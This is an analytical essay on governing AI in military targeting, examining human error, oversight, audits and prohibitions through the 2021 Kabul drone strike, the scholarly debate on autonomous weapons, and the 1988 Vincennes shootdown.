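# Human error, oversight and audit in the governance of military AI

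## Human error in the use of force, and four ways to govern it

The governance of military AI covers the rules, tests, reviews and bans by which states try to control how their armed forces use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns targeting, or deciding whom or what to attack. Armed forces got targets wrong long before they had software to help them, and they still do, for example when soldiers misread a video feed or work from an old map.

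People draw opposite lessons from such mistakes. Proponents of automation expect faster data processing and pattern recognition to reduce human error and spare civilians. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, contrasts that hope with reports from the war in Gaza, where using software to speed up targeting risked encouraging reliance on output that nobody had verified. Which side is right about a given strike depends a good deal on where in the process the mistake arose.

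### The targeting process

The targeting process, also called the kill chain, runs from choosing what to attack, through the strike itself, to checking the result. Each country has its own version. The American version has six phases. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual for operations that combine several services, describes them in detail. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but did not publish it, so the 2018 edition remains the newest one available to the public. Bloomberg News reviewed the revised text, and NDTV published its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

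The process begins with the commander of the joint force, who states what the operation is for, ranks priorities and sets the criteria by which subordinates identify targets. Any looseness in these criteria carries through to every later step. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025), says that meaningful AI support at this level is probably still an aspiration, though wargaming software may influence a commander's goals indirectly.

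Much of the desk work happens in the next step, target development. Analysts study an enemy's air defences or fuel supply as a system, pick out the parts that matter and open an electronic folder on each possible target. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, which means checking again whether it is what the analysts think it is. Vetting is optional. The commander asks for it when the risk of a wrong characterisation is high or when a site may have civilian as well as military uses. The US Department of Defense advises against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if vetting raises doubts. A board or similar body then validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Staff also keep a no-strike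 list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, and should update it continuously.

Software reportedly already nominates and ranks targets at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a program that flags a person because his daily habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion. That inference can be wrong. A building's record can also be years out of date, or a protected site can be missing from the no-strike list. An error that enters a folder at this stage looks like an established fact to everyone who opens the folder later.

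Planners then work out which weapon would produce the intended effect, and the commander decides what to strike and assigns forces. Blanchard and Bruun report that at least one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. A planner can underestimate how far a blast will carry or how many people sleep in the building next door. A commander who has to review a long list of targets in a short meeting can end up approving them as a formality.

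In the execution phase, crews find the target, fix its position, track it, decide how to attack it, engage it and assess the effect. An autonomous weapon operates only in this phase, whereas decision-support software may have contributed well before it. In deliberate targeting, planners schedule the attack in advance, and the crew can draw on a full target folder. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards of care apply, but the US Department of Defense accepts that analysts may know such a target in less detail before the strike. The obvious danger is mistaken identity, but a correct identification can also become outdated, for example if a family walks into the yard after the commander gives approval.

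In the last step, combat assessment, analysts estimate the damage, sometimes with software. If they count the destroyed buildings but miss the dead civilians, nobody corrects the target folder, and the same mistake can recur in the next strike.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. It compares its sensor data with a target profile that people wrote beforehand. The operator may therefore not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where, as Anews explained in a November 2026 guide to the debate. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. A drone that a pilot flies and fires by remote control does not count, however advanced it is.

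A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions, while the decision to attack stays formally with a person. Some systems only filter and flag information, and others also forecast events, such as where enemy troops will move, or recommend a particular target.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it attacks him unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it displays the identification on a screen, and harm follows only if somebody accepts it and acts on it. According to Blanchard and Bruun, controls on autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limits that people set before launch, such as target types, area and duration, and on some means of intervening afterwards, while safety with decision support depends on whether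 users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

The difference also decides which rules apply. The main American rule, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, governs weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The semi-autonomous class includes certain guided missiles that use autonomous functions to reach a target a human has identified, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. But the directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The treaty talks in Geneva also concern autonomous weapons. A program that compiles a list of targets can therefore fall outside both, even though the directive covers the missile that flies to one of them. The law of armed conflict applies to the use of both the program and the missile.

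In practice, a setting can move the same weapon from one category to the other. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes of a military pressing ahead with AI in weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The unpublished doctrine of April 2026 may blur the categories further. According to NDTV, it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

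### Where the errors come from

Much of the vocabulary safety researchers use for mistakes in complex organisations comes from the British psychologist James Reason. His article for doctors, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), separates active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a slip, a misjudgement or a breach of procedure. Its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness in design, data, staffing or procedure that goes unnoticed until it combines with someone's mistake. It results from a decision by designers, procedure writers or managers that may have been sensible at the time. Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and shifting. A single hole rarely causes an accident, which usually requires holes in many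 slices to line up.

In a hypothetical targeting case, a clinic moves into an empty warehouse, but the understaffed office that keeps the no-strike list does not enter the new address. Four months later, an analyst at the end of a long shift sees men carrying crates into the warehouse and takes them for fighters storing ammunition. He checks the list, as procedure requires, finds nothing and passes the target on. His misreading is the active failure, and the neglected list is the latent condition. Punishing him would not correct the list, so the next analyst could make the same mistake.

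That is why Reason thought it more important to ask how the defences failed than who blundered. He still called some unsafe acts egregious, and he wanted organisations to agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy conduct. His model fits war imperfectly because an enemy, unlike anyone in a hospital, is searching for the holes in the defences, with camouflage, decoys or poisoned data.

Reason (1995) writes in *Understanding adverse events* that organisations can moderate human fallibility but cannot eliminate it. This still applies to automated systems, although an advocate of automation could quote it as a case for removing the human. Software does prevent some active failures, since it does not tire at the end of a shift, but people still choose the training data, the target profile and the threshold for an alarm months or years ahead. Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous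 weapons and decision-support systems can both require targeting decisions as early as design and development. In Reason's terms, some of the error shifts from active to latent failures, where one bad choice can recur in every strike that relies on it.

An armed force that removes the operator may also lose a safeguard. Reason drew on studies of nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which had unusually few accidents, and where people's ability to adjust to changing events was among the most important protections. An operator who sometimes misreads a screen can also notice when it is wrong. Evidence is needed to establish whether removing the operator reduces wrongful strikes, and the answer may well differ between shooting down missiles and picking out individuals in a city.

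There are two kinds of identification error. A false positive is a civilian, friendly unit or civilian object that a person or system wrongly identifies as a target. A missed target is a real threat that goes unnoticed. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 men, 100 are fighters. Software flags 90 of the fighters and 5 per cent of the other 9,900 men, or 495. This 5 per cent error rate produces a list of 585 names, about 85 per cent of which are wrong. If analysts demand stronger evidence, the software might flag only 0.5 per cent of the men who are not fighters, about 50, but find only 60 fighters. Nearly half the list would still be wrong, and the software would miss 40 fighters instead of 10. A crew defending a ship against missiles will want a different setting from an analyst compiling a list of people to kill, because a single miss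 may be fatal to the crew.

The person who checks such a list is supposed to remove the false positives. Automation bias makes this less likely. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag.

### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, places duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack. Distinction requires them to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller weapon, waiting, or calling off the attack.

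Proportionality does not rule out all civilian deaths, and no formula converts lives into military advantage, so someone has to weigh one against the other. The law assesses that judgement on the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who took the feasible precautions can therefore kill civilians by an honest mistake without breaking the law. Such strikes are plainly failures of the targeting process, but reducing their number requires measures other than prosecution.

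### Four means of control

Human oversight is the safeguard closest to the strike. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. The paper adds the condition that overseers must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. An organisation that gives people the responsibility without the power creates an illusion of control. In a targeting cell, the person approving a strike therefore needs information, time and the authority to refuse. Four outside means of control can help secure these conditions or can rule out certain weapons altogether.

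Government regulation is the set of rules a state makes for how its forces and suppliers approve and use weapons. Officials apply these rules mainly before a weapon is fielded, when a programme has to submit its design, legal review and test results, and they can withhold approval. The US Department of Defense says its directive aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive sets conditions for weapons but prohibits no particular system, as Breaking Defense reported when the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. It is also easier to change than a statute, because the department can rewrite it. In June 2026 a US Senate committee endorsed a draft that would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons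 Rules*.

Technical assurance is evidence from testing, analysis and monitoring that a system performs as required in its conditions of use. Developers and test agencies produce it before fielding and, if monitoring is funded, afterwards. Performance in those conditions is difficult to assure because AI systems are prone to fail in environments their designers did not build them for. Bad test results do not stop a system from being used unless an official with authority acts on them. However, engineers can build in limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and these work even when no one is monitoring it.

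In an independent audit, a body outside the chain that built, approved or used the system examines it. This body might be a legislature's audit office or a commission of inquiry. Auditors rely on access to records, logs and interviews, and they can usually publish findings and make recommendations but not give orders. Audits often take place after harm has occurred, but they can start earlier. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, follows a military AI system through nine stages, from before development to retirement, and lists continuous legal and technological audits among the practices that experts recommended for every stage.

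A prohibition bans a class of weapon, or a way of using it, however well the weapon performs in tests. States have banned blinding lasers by treaty. A prohibition's effectiveness depends on whether its definition fits the weapon and whether governments accept the rule. Acceptance is hard to get in Geneva, where the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so individual countries can block a proposal that many others support.

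| Means | Who acts | When | On what evidence | Power to stop something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | Defence ministry or legislature | Mostly before use; standing orders also apply during it | Designs, legal reviews, test results | Can refuse approval or restrict use, but can also change its own rules |
| Technical assurance | Developers and test agencies | Before use, and during it through monitoring | Measured performance | None over approval; built-in limits can halt a weapon |
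| Independent audit | Body outside the responsible chain | Usually after use; possible at any stage | Records, logs, interviews | Usually none; publishes and recommends |
| Prohibition | States, jointly or each for itself | Before use | A judgement about the class of weapon or use | Complete in law for states that accept it; depends on compliance |

Most of these powers are exercised long before or after an analyst misreads a screen. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time overseers, who can halt or override a single output, from systemic overseers, who watch performance over many tasks and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers, who enforce regulations and contracts. An armed force may have competent systemic and compliance overseers and still have nobody on duty who can stop a particular strike.

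## The Kabul strike of 2021 and the case for replacing human judgement

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the organisation after the strike. Three of Ahmadi's children died with him, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* (2021), and the dead also included children aged two and three.

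The people who chose this target watched live video, read intelligence reports and wrongly decided that the car carried a bomb. Some lawyers and engineers argue that machines would make fewer such mistakes, and this strike is a fair case for testing that claim.

### Eight hours over Kabul

At the time of the strike, the United States was evacuating people through Kabul's airport. Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at one of the airport's gates. At a press briefing on 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, gave a detailed account of what followed, and U.S. Central Command (2021) published the transcript.

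In the 36 hours before the strike, more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks reached commanders at the airport and the strike cell, the team in Qatar that ran the operation. Some reports supported one another and some conflicted. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. The Americans also believed that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound, and had as many as six Reaper drones watching it on the morning of 29 August.

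At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The drones followed the car as it picked up another man with a bag and drove on to an office compound, where the men unloaded bags and jugs late in the morning. Around the same time, the Americans received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the car returned to the office, and several men filled its boot with objects that the analysts took for explosives. The driver then dropped off his passengers. At 4:51 p.m. he backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest the car had come all day. A man walked up to the car, the strike cell took him for an accomplice, and the missile hit at 4:53.

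Much of this had an innocent explanation. The office belonged to Ahmadi's employer and the courtyard to his family. Twelve days after the strike, The New York Times reported that the containers in the boot held water he was taking home.

The strike cell took precautions, but they rested on the same wrong belief. To protect bystanders, it waited until the car had stopped and set the missile to explode inside it. It thought that only two men were in the courtyard. Afterwards it reported a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb. Analysts later judged that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause, though they could not rule out a small amount of explosive.

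McKenzie told reporters that the strike had not been rushed, and at the same briefing he said there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", a record of how someone ordinarily spends his days. These statements are compatible, because the analysts had eight hours of video of one man's working day but nothing to compare it with. Their first lead had some basis, since according to McKenzie militants fired rockets at the airfield from the first compound less than 24 hours later. But once the car's visit to that compound had made them suspicious, the analysts interpreted everything else the driver did in that light.

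### The inspector general's review

After Central Command investigated the strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second review by people outside the strike planners' chain of command, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, led the review. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he took 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His review was closer to an independent audit than the first investigation was, although Said still worked for the department whose strike he was examining.

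Said attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that he considered the interpretation of the intelligence flawed. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people.

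Said also found that the video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike, which the strike cell had missed. He cautioned that he had weeks to study the data, while the cell had only hours. Unlike the cell, he also knew that there were children to look for.

The long surveillance was the main safeguard against a mistaken identification. It failed because the people watching shared a starting assumption and interpreted the additional hours of video to fit it. To counter this, Said recommended adding a "red team" to strike cells, meaning people whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. He also recommended better information sharing and better checks for civilians before a strike.

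His full report stayed secret, and Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* criticised the Pentagon for publishing only a single-page fact sheet. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is classified too. The New York Times had to sue to obtain the drone video and 66 redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that those pages show the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day. Yet on 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

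Said recommended no disciplinary action but passed his report to commanders who could still discipline those involved, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. In December 2021 the Pentagon said that nobody would be punished, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kabul airstrike* described in its headline as "No Accountability". Austin had accepted the advice of two senior commanders, including McKenzie, who had said in September that he was fully responsible. The Pentagon later set up civilian-protection teams but has since cut them back.

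### The argument for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had made the case for machines more than a decade before Kabul. In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, he argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has better information, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It would also feel no anger or desire for revenge. Arkin hoped that machines would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe, which is close to what Said later found in the Kabul strike cell. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any that violated them. He expected robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly.

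In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, turned this into a broad attack on the critics of such weapons. He thinks they compare machines with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and does what he has decided to do. In his example, a soldier comes upon children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. A calm, rested soldier might understand the scene, but a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has just lost a friend and is in the middle of a noisy firefight may well misread the mother's expression, mistake the game for an attack or pull the trigger by reflex.

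Much of Heller's evidence comes from experimental psychology. In experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues, police officers glimpsed black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects and had to decide at once whether to shoot. They mistakenly shot black men far more often than white men. The officers needed to be less sure before firing at a black man, although race did not affect how well they could tell a gun from a phone. In a similar study by Kevin Fleming and colleagues, military cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress.

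These results bear on Kabul and slightly complicate Heller's argument. The officers' problem was partly how much certainty they required, and a machine also applies a certainty threshold. Momentary fear would not make software lower that threshold for one ethnic group, but its designers or data could lead it to do so consistently.

Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do, but he does not claim that they can replace soldiers everywhere now. He accepts that human understanding will still matter in some situations, including the one with the toy guns. The objection he finds most persuasive is that if machines reduce the deaths of soldiers and civilians, democratic governments may find it easier to go to war. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

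### The missing benchmark for human error

Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that militaries keep much of the relevant information secret and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Such statistics are needed to support a claim that a machine makes fewer mistakes than people.

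There is no agreement on a tolerable error rate for military AI. Bo asks whether a weapon that is wrong half the time would be indiscriminate by its nature, or whether the figure should be 70 per cent, and finds no settled answer. She notes that in medicine people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from doctors. An accuracy rate describes performance on a sample of data and may not hold in the new circumstances that war constantly produces.

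In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply in the same symposium, Heller (2025) calls the missing benchmark a legitimate concern but not a fatal one. Psychologists cannot expose their subjects to a real danger of death, but they have studied how stress, lack of sleep and overload affect decisions. There are also extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. Heller would require a machine to comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would in the same kind of combat, rather than meet a fixed standard, and the state that wants to use it would have to show that it does. He thinks machines may meet this requirement fairly soon in the air and at sea, but in dense cities perhaps decades from now or never.

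But the two kinds of data he cites would not fill the gap. Laboratory studies can show that tired people make more mistakes, but not how often strikes hit the wrong people. Shooting statistics measure whether a weapon hits what its user aims at. In Kabul the missile hit the car as planned, so the strike would count as a success in a table of hits and misses.

A useful human benchmark would need the number of strikes of a given type, the number that wrongly killed civilians, and a reliable way of identifying those wrongful strikes. The Kabul strike came to light under unusual conditions, with reporters in the city and the world's attention on the evacuation. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes the American admission as an exception in a war where US actions had, by credible accounts, killed thousands of civilians. If a force does not look for its mistakes, its recorded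 error rate will be too low and any machine will look worse by comparison, while counting only notorious disasters can make the human rate look too high.

This matters most for Heller's own rule, which puts the burden of proof on the state. A state that has never measured its soldiers' errors cannot meet that burden, however good its machine is. His position therefore supports measuring those errors before replacing any of them, at least for attacks like the one in Kabul. Bo would still object that a low error rate does not amount to legal judgement.

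*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* suggests that it is better to compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones than to compare machines with humans. That is closer to the choice a commander faces, since somebody will decide when and where to launch the autonomous weapon. Bo makes the related point that many states are combining people and machines, so the errors of each will be hard to separate. Heller replies that some poorer states, such as Ukraine, will use autonomous weapons as direct substitutes for soldiers. He accepts that mixed teams need study, but he considers it an empirical question whether software helps people choose lawful targets or gets in their way.

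### Recognising an object and judging its status

Bo's second argument is that the law requires more of a targeting decision than recognising an object as a truck or a person as someone with a rifle. A person with a rifle may be a guard, a fighter or someone who has just stopped fighting, and whether a strike is proportionate depends on its context. She reports that many states acknowledge that it is still difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in hostilities.

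Heller thinks critics exaggerate this. He argues that the law mostly works with visible categories, such as uniforms, tanks and raised hands, so that soldiers can apply it under pressure. If telling a pickup from a tank is a matter of knowing what each looks like, a machine can learn to do it, and he adds that people are not very good at it. He concedes that some cases depend on more than appearance, especially when a civilian may be taking part in the fighting.

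In the Kabul strike, the operators correctly identified a white Corolla but misjudged what its driver intended to do and what was in the boot, neither of which was visible from the air. A perfect object detector would have identified only a car, some men and some containers. Heller says that drone operators lack the behavioural cues needed to read someone's intentions, so human insight offered little protection here. But that is not evidence that a machine would have done better with the same images.

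Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who also replied to Heller, reject the terms of his argument more thoroughly. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they hold that it matters in itself that machines have no conception of the value of life. Heller asks why this should outweigh civilian lives if machines turn out to kill fewer civilians. Even perfect statistics would not settle this disagreement, because it concerns who may decide to kill as well as how often they get it wrong.

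People also make choices that shape the machine, from labelling its training data to deciding that its results are good enough. Bo cites research in which facial recognition programs performed worse on women and on people with darker skin. She also gives the example of a system that treats frequent changes of phone number, together with other indicators, as a sign that someone is a combatant. That rule is a human assumption, and it may also fit someone who is poor or displaced.

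Heller answers that people have biases too, and that machines are easier to train. They can practise far more situations than a soldier can, they do not need sleep, and their training does not have to include fear because they do not feel it. Researchers have reduced bias in AI systems outside the military, while attempts to remove it from human judgement have done poorly in complex situations. The argument is reasonable where there is plenty of realistic data and someone can establish the right answer. Realistic data and confirmed answers are both scarce when the question is whether a car holds a bomb. If a force wrongly kills a man and records him as a militant, the false record may become training data.

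### Who answers for an honest mistake

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of an accountability gap, in which a machine kills civilians unlawfully and no one can be held criminally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the person who launched the weapon may have had neither.

Heller replies that such gaps already exist. If a reliable missile malfunctions, the soldier who fired it has committed no crime unless he suspected that it might. The same is true of a soldier who genuinely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it. Autonomous weapons would therefore raise a new problem only if they made the gap larger, and Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets. The Kabul strike supports his claim that the gap already exists. It involved no autonomous weapon, yet ten people died, investigators found an honest mistake, and nobody was punished.

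Bo agrees that the gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws aimed at intended harm and partly to a lack of political will to address unintended harm. She relies here on *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), in which the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan describe how responsibility is lost as a strike moves through an organisation. The specialist who estimates casualties may feel that the commander pushed him towards a low figure. The commander approves the strike because the figure is acceptable and the information appears sound. When civilians die, both can blame the target folder or missing intelligence.

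Hathaway and Khan could draw on more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Khan had obtained the assessments and visited many of the sites. None of the records that The New York Times described in December 2021 contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary measure. The files cannot be used to calculate the missing error rate, because they cover only incidents that somebody reported and the military chose to assess. But they suggest that calling each case a mistake can hide recurring failures, and that an organisation can correct these without first proving that an individual committed a crime.

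Automation could make responsibility easier or harder to trace. Software can log what it displayed and when, which would help an investigator more than a witness's memory does. But it also adds programmers, data labellers and testers to the people involved. Bo warns that courts may respond by blaming whoever was closest to the machine. She gives the example of aviation, where blame for accidents stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She expects legal responsibility to shift towards failures of supervision and towards risks that developers and commanders should have foreseen, though no court has yet tried a war crime involving AI targeting.

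Heller is right that a gap in criminal liability is not by itself a reason to prefer human soldiers. But he measures the problem by the number of mistakes that go unpunished, while Bo is also concerned with whether anyone can trace a mistake and prevent the next one. That could be harder with a machine, even one that made half as many errors, if it left a worse record of each.

### What a machine would have changed in Kabul

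The missed child is the best evidence for automation. Software that detects people in video can examine every frame of every feed without fatigue, and an alarm two minutes before impact might have stopped the attack. But it might not have worked, because when Central Command reviewed the footage, it found only a few partly obscured forms, briefly visible. A detector sensitive enough to flag them might also raise so many false alarms that crews would ignore it. Even if it had worked, that would be an argument for decision support, in which a person receives the warning and holds fire, rather than for removing that person.

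Software might also have reduced the communication failures by showing the strike cell, the drone crews and the commanders at the airport the same information. It could have checked each stop against a list of aid organisations' offices, but this would have helped only if the list was current and included the office the Corolla kept returning to. McKenzie's remark that the Americans "now know" whose office it was suggests that the people watching did not know on the day.

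Confirmation bias is harder to remove through automation. Suppose an analyst starts by giving a car a 1 per cent chance of carrying a bomb. He then makes five independent observations, such as a bag changing hands or men loading containers, and judges each to be three times as likely if the driver is a bomber as if he is not. His estimate rises to about 71 per cent. But aid workers also carry bags and load containers. If each observation is only 1.1 times as likely with a bomber, his estimate should be about 1.6 per cent.

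A program would do this arithmetic consistently, without an analyst's attachment to a first theory. But people would still have had to estimate the two ratios, because no large collection of videos exists of suicide bombers and aid workers going about their day in Kabul. They would probably have been the same people who mistook the containers for explosives. If they had entered three, the program would also have produced 71 per cent, and the figure would have looked more objective than an analyst's hunch.

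Fear and fatigue, which are central to Heller's case, explain less here than they would in a street battle, because the strike cell was in Qatar and not under fire. It did work under the pressure of an expected attack, and Stars and Stripes (2021) lists the heightened threat among the causes Said identified. An autonomous weapon would not have felt that pressure, but it would have applied whatever standard its commanders set, and they would have felt it. Commanders authorised the Kabul strike as self-defence on a standard of "reasonable certainty", and McKenzie said that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher one.

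An autonomous weapon would also have relied on the same intelligence, which pointed to a white Corolla and one compound. With that combination as its target profile, it would have found a match at 8:52 in the morning, when Ahmadi's car pulled up. The analysts took eight more hours to reach the same wrong conclusion, but in that time somebody could still have found out where he worked.

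## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

The strike cell that killed Zemari Ahmadi had eight hours to find out who he was. Air-defence crews usually have minutes, and sometimes less than one. Armed forces therefore automated much of air defence decades ago, and some of the best-documented mistakes by people working with automated weapons come from that field.

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its computers were tracking correctly, after crew members misreported what the plane was doing. In March and April 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet that the Patriot system had misidentified as missiles. It seems that the captain of the Vincennes should have trusted the ship's computers, but that the Patriot crews should have trusted their system less.

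### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. A year earlier Iraqi aircraft had attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. The United States then revised its rules of engagement and told captains they could fire without waiting to be shot at. By the end of June 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and American intelligence was warning of an attack over the 4 July holiday.

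On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired on its helicopter. At 6:47 Greenwich time Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. It climbed normally and stayed within its assigned airway, which passed almost directly over the ship.

In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. The first error was misidentifying the plane. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code. But the ship's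 identification supervisor selected the plane as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the area his equipment was querying stayed at Bandar Abbas, because he had to move it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered, and that day's atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

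The ship broadcast repeated warnings on a military and a civilian emergency frequency. The airline pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the civilian frequency. The warnings also did not clearly identify the aircraft they were intended for, and one was addressed to an "Iranian F-14".

When the plane was 28 nautical miles away, the crew of the Vincennes told the regional commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. He agreed, on condition that they warned the plane first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the crew's reports. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, let the plane pass the 20-mile mark because his sensors had picked up none of the radar signals a fighter might emit. He turned the firing key at 6:54:05. The first missile hit 38 seconds later, and everyone on board the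 plane died.

### The tapes and the crew's account

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. The Aegis tapes contradicted the report that the ship sent later that day.

| | Aegis data | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III only | Mode II, the code linked to F-14s, and a wrong Mode III code |
| Height | About 12,400 feet and climbing when Rogers turned the key | 7,800 feet and descending |
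| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

The plane did pass through 7,800 feet on the way down, but only about half a minute after the missile hit it. Several of the ship's crew still remembered seeing that altitude before or during the launch.

The altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until the plane was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed data over the ship's internal circuit, began calling out that it was descending. His own display would have shown a steady climb. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude live. His air-warfare adviser had a console that did, but passed on the reports without looking at it. The adviser later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

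A second check had weakened. For operations in the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and put a less experienced man in that officer's old post. When the system prompted the replacement to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button several times. Fogarty concluded that the petty officer saw the replacement as a weak leader and began to take the lead himself.

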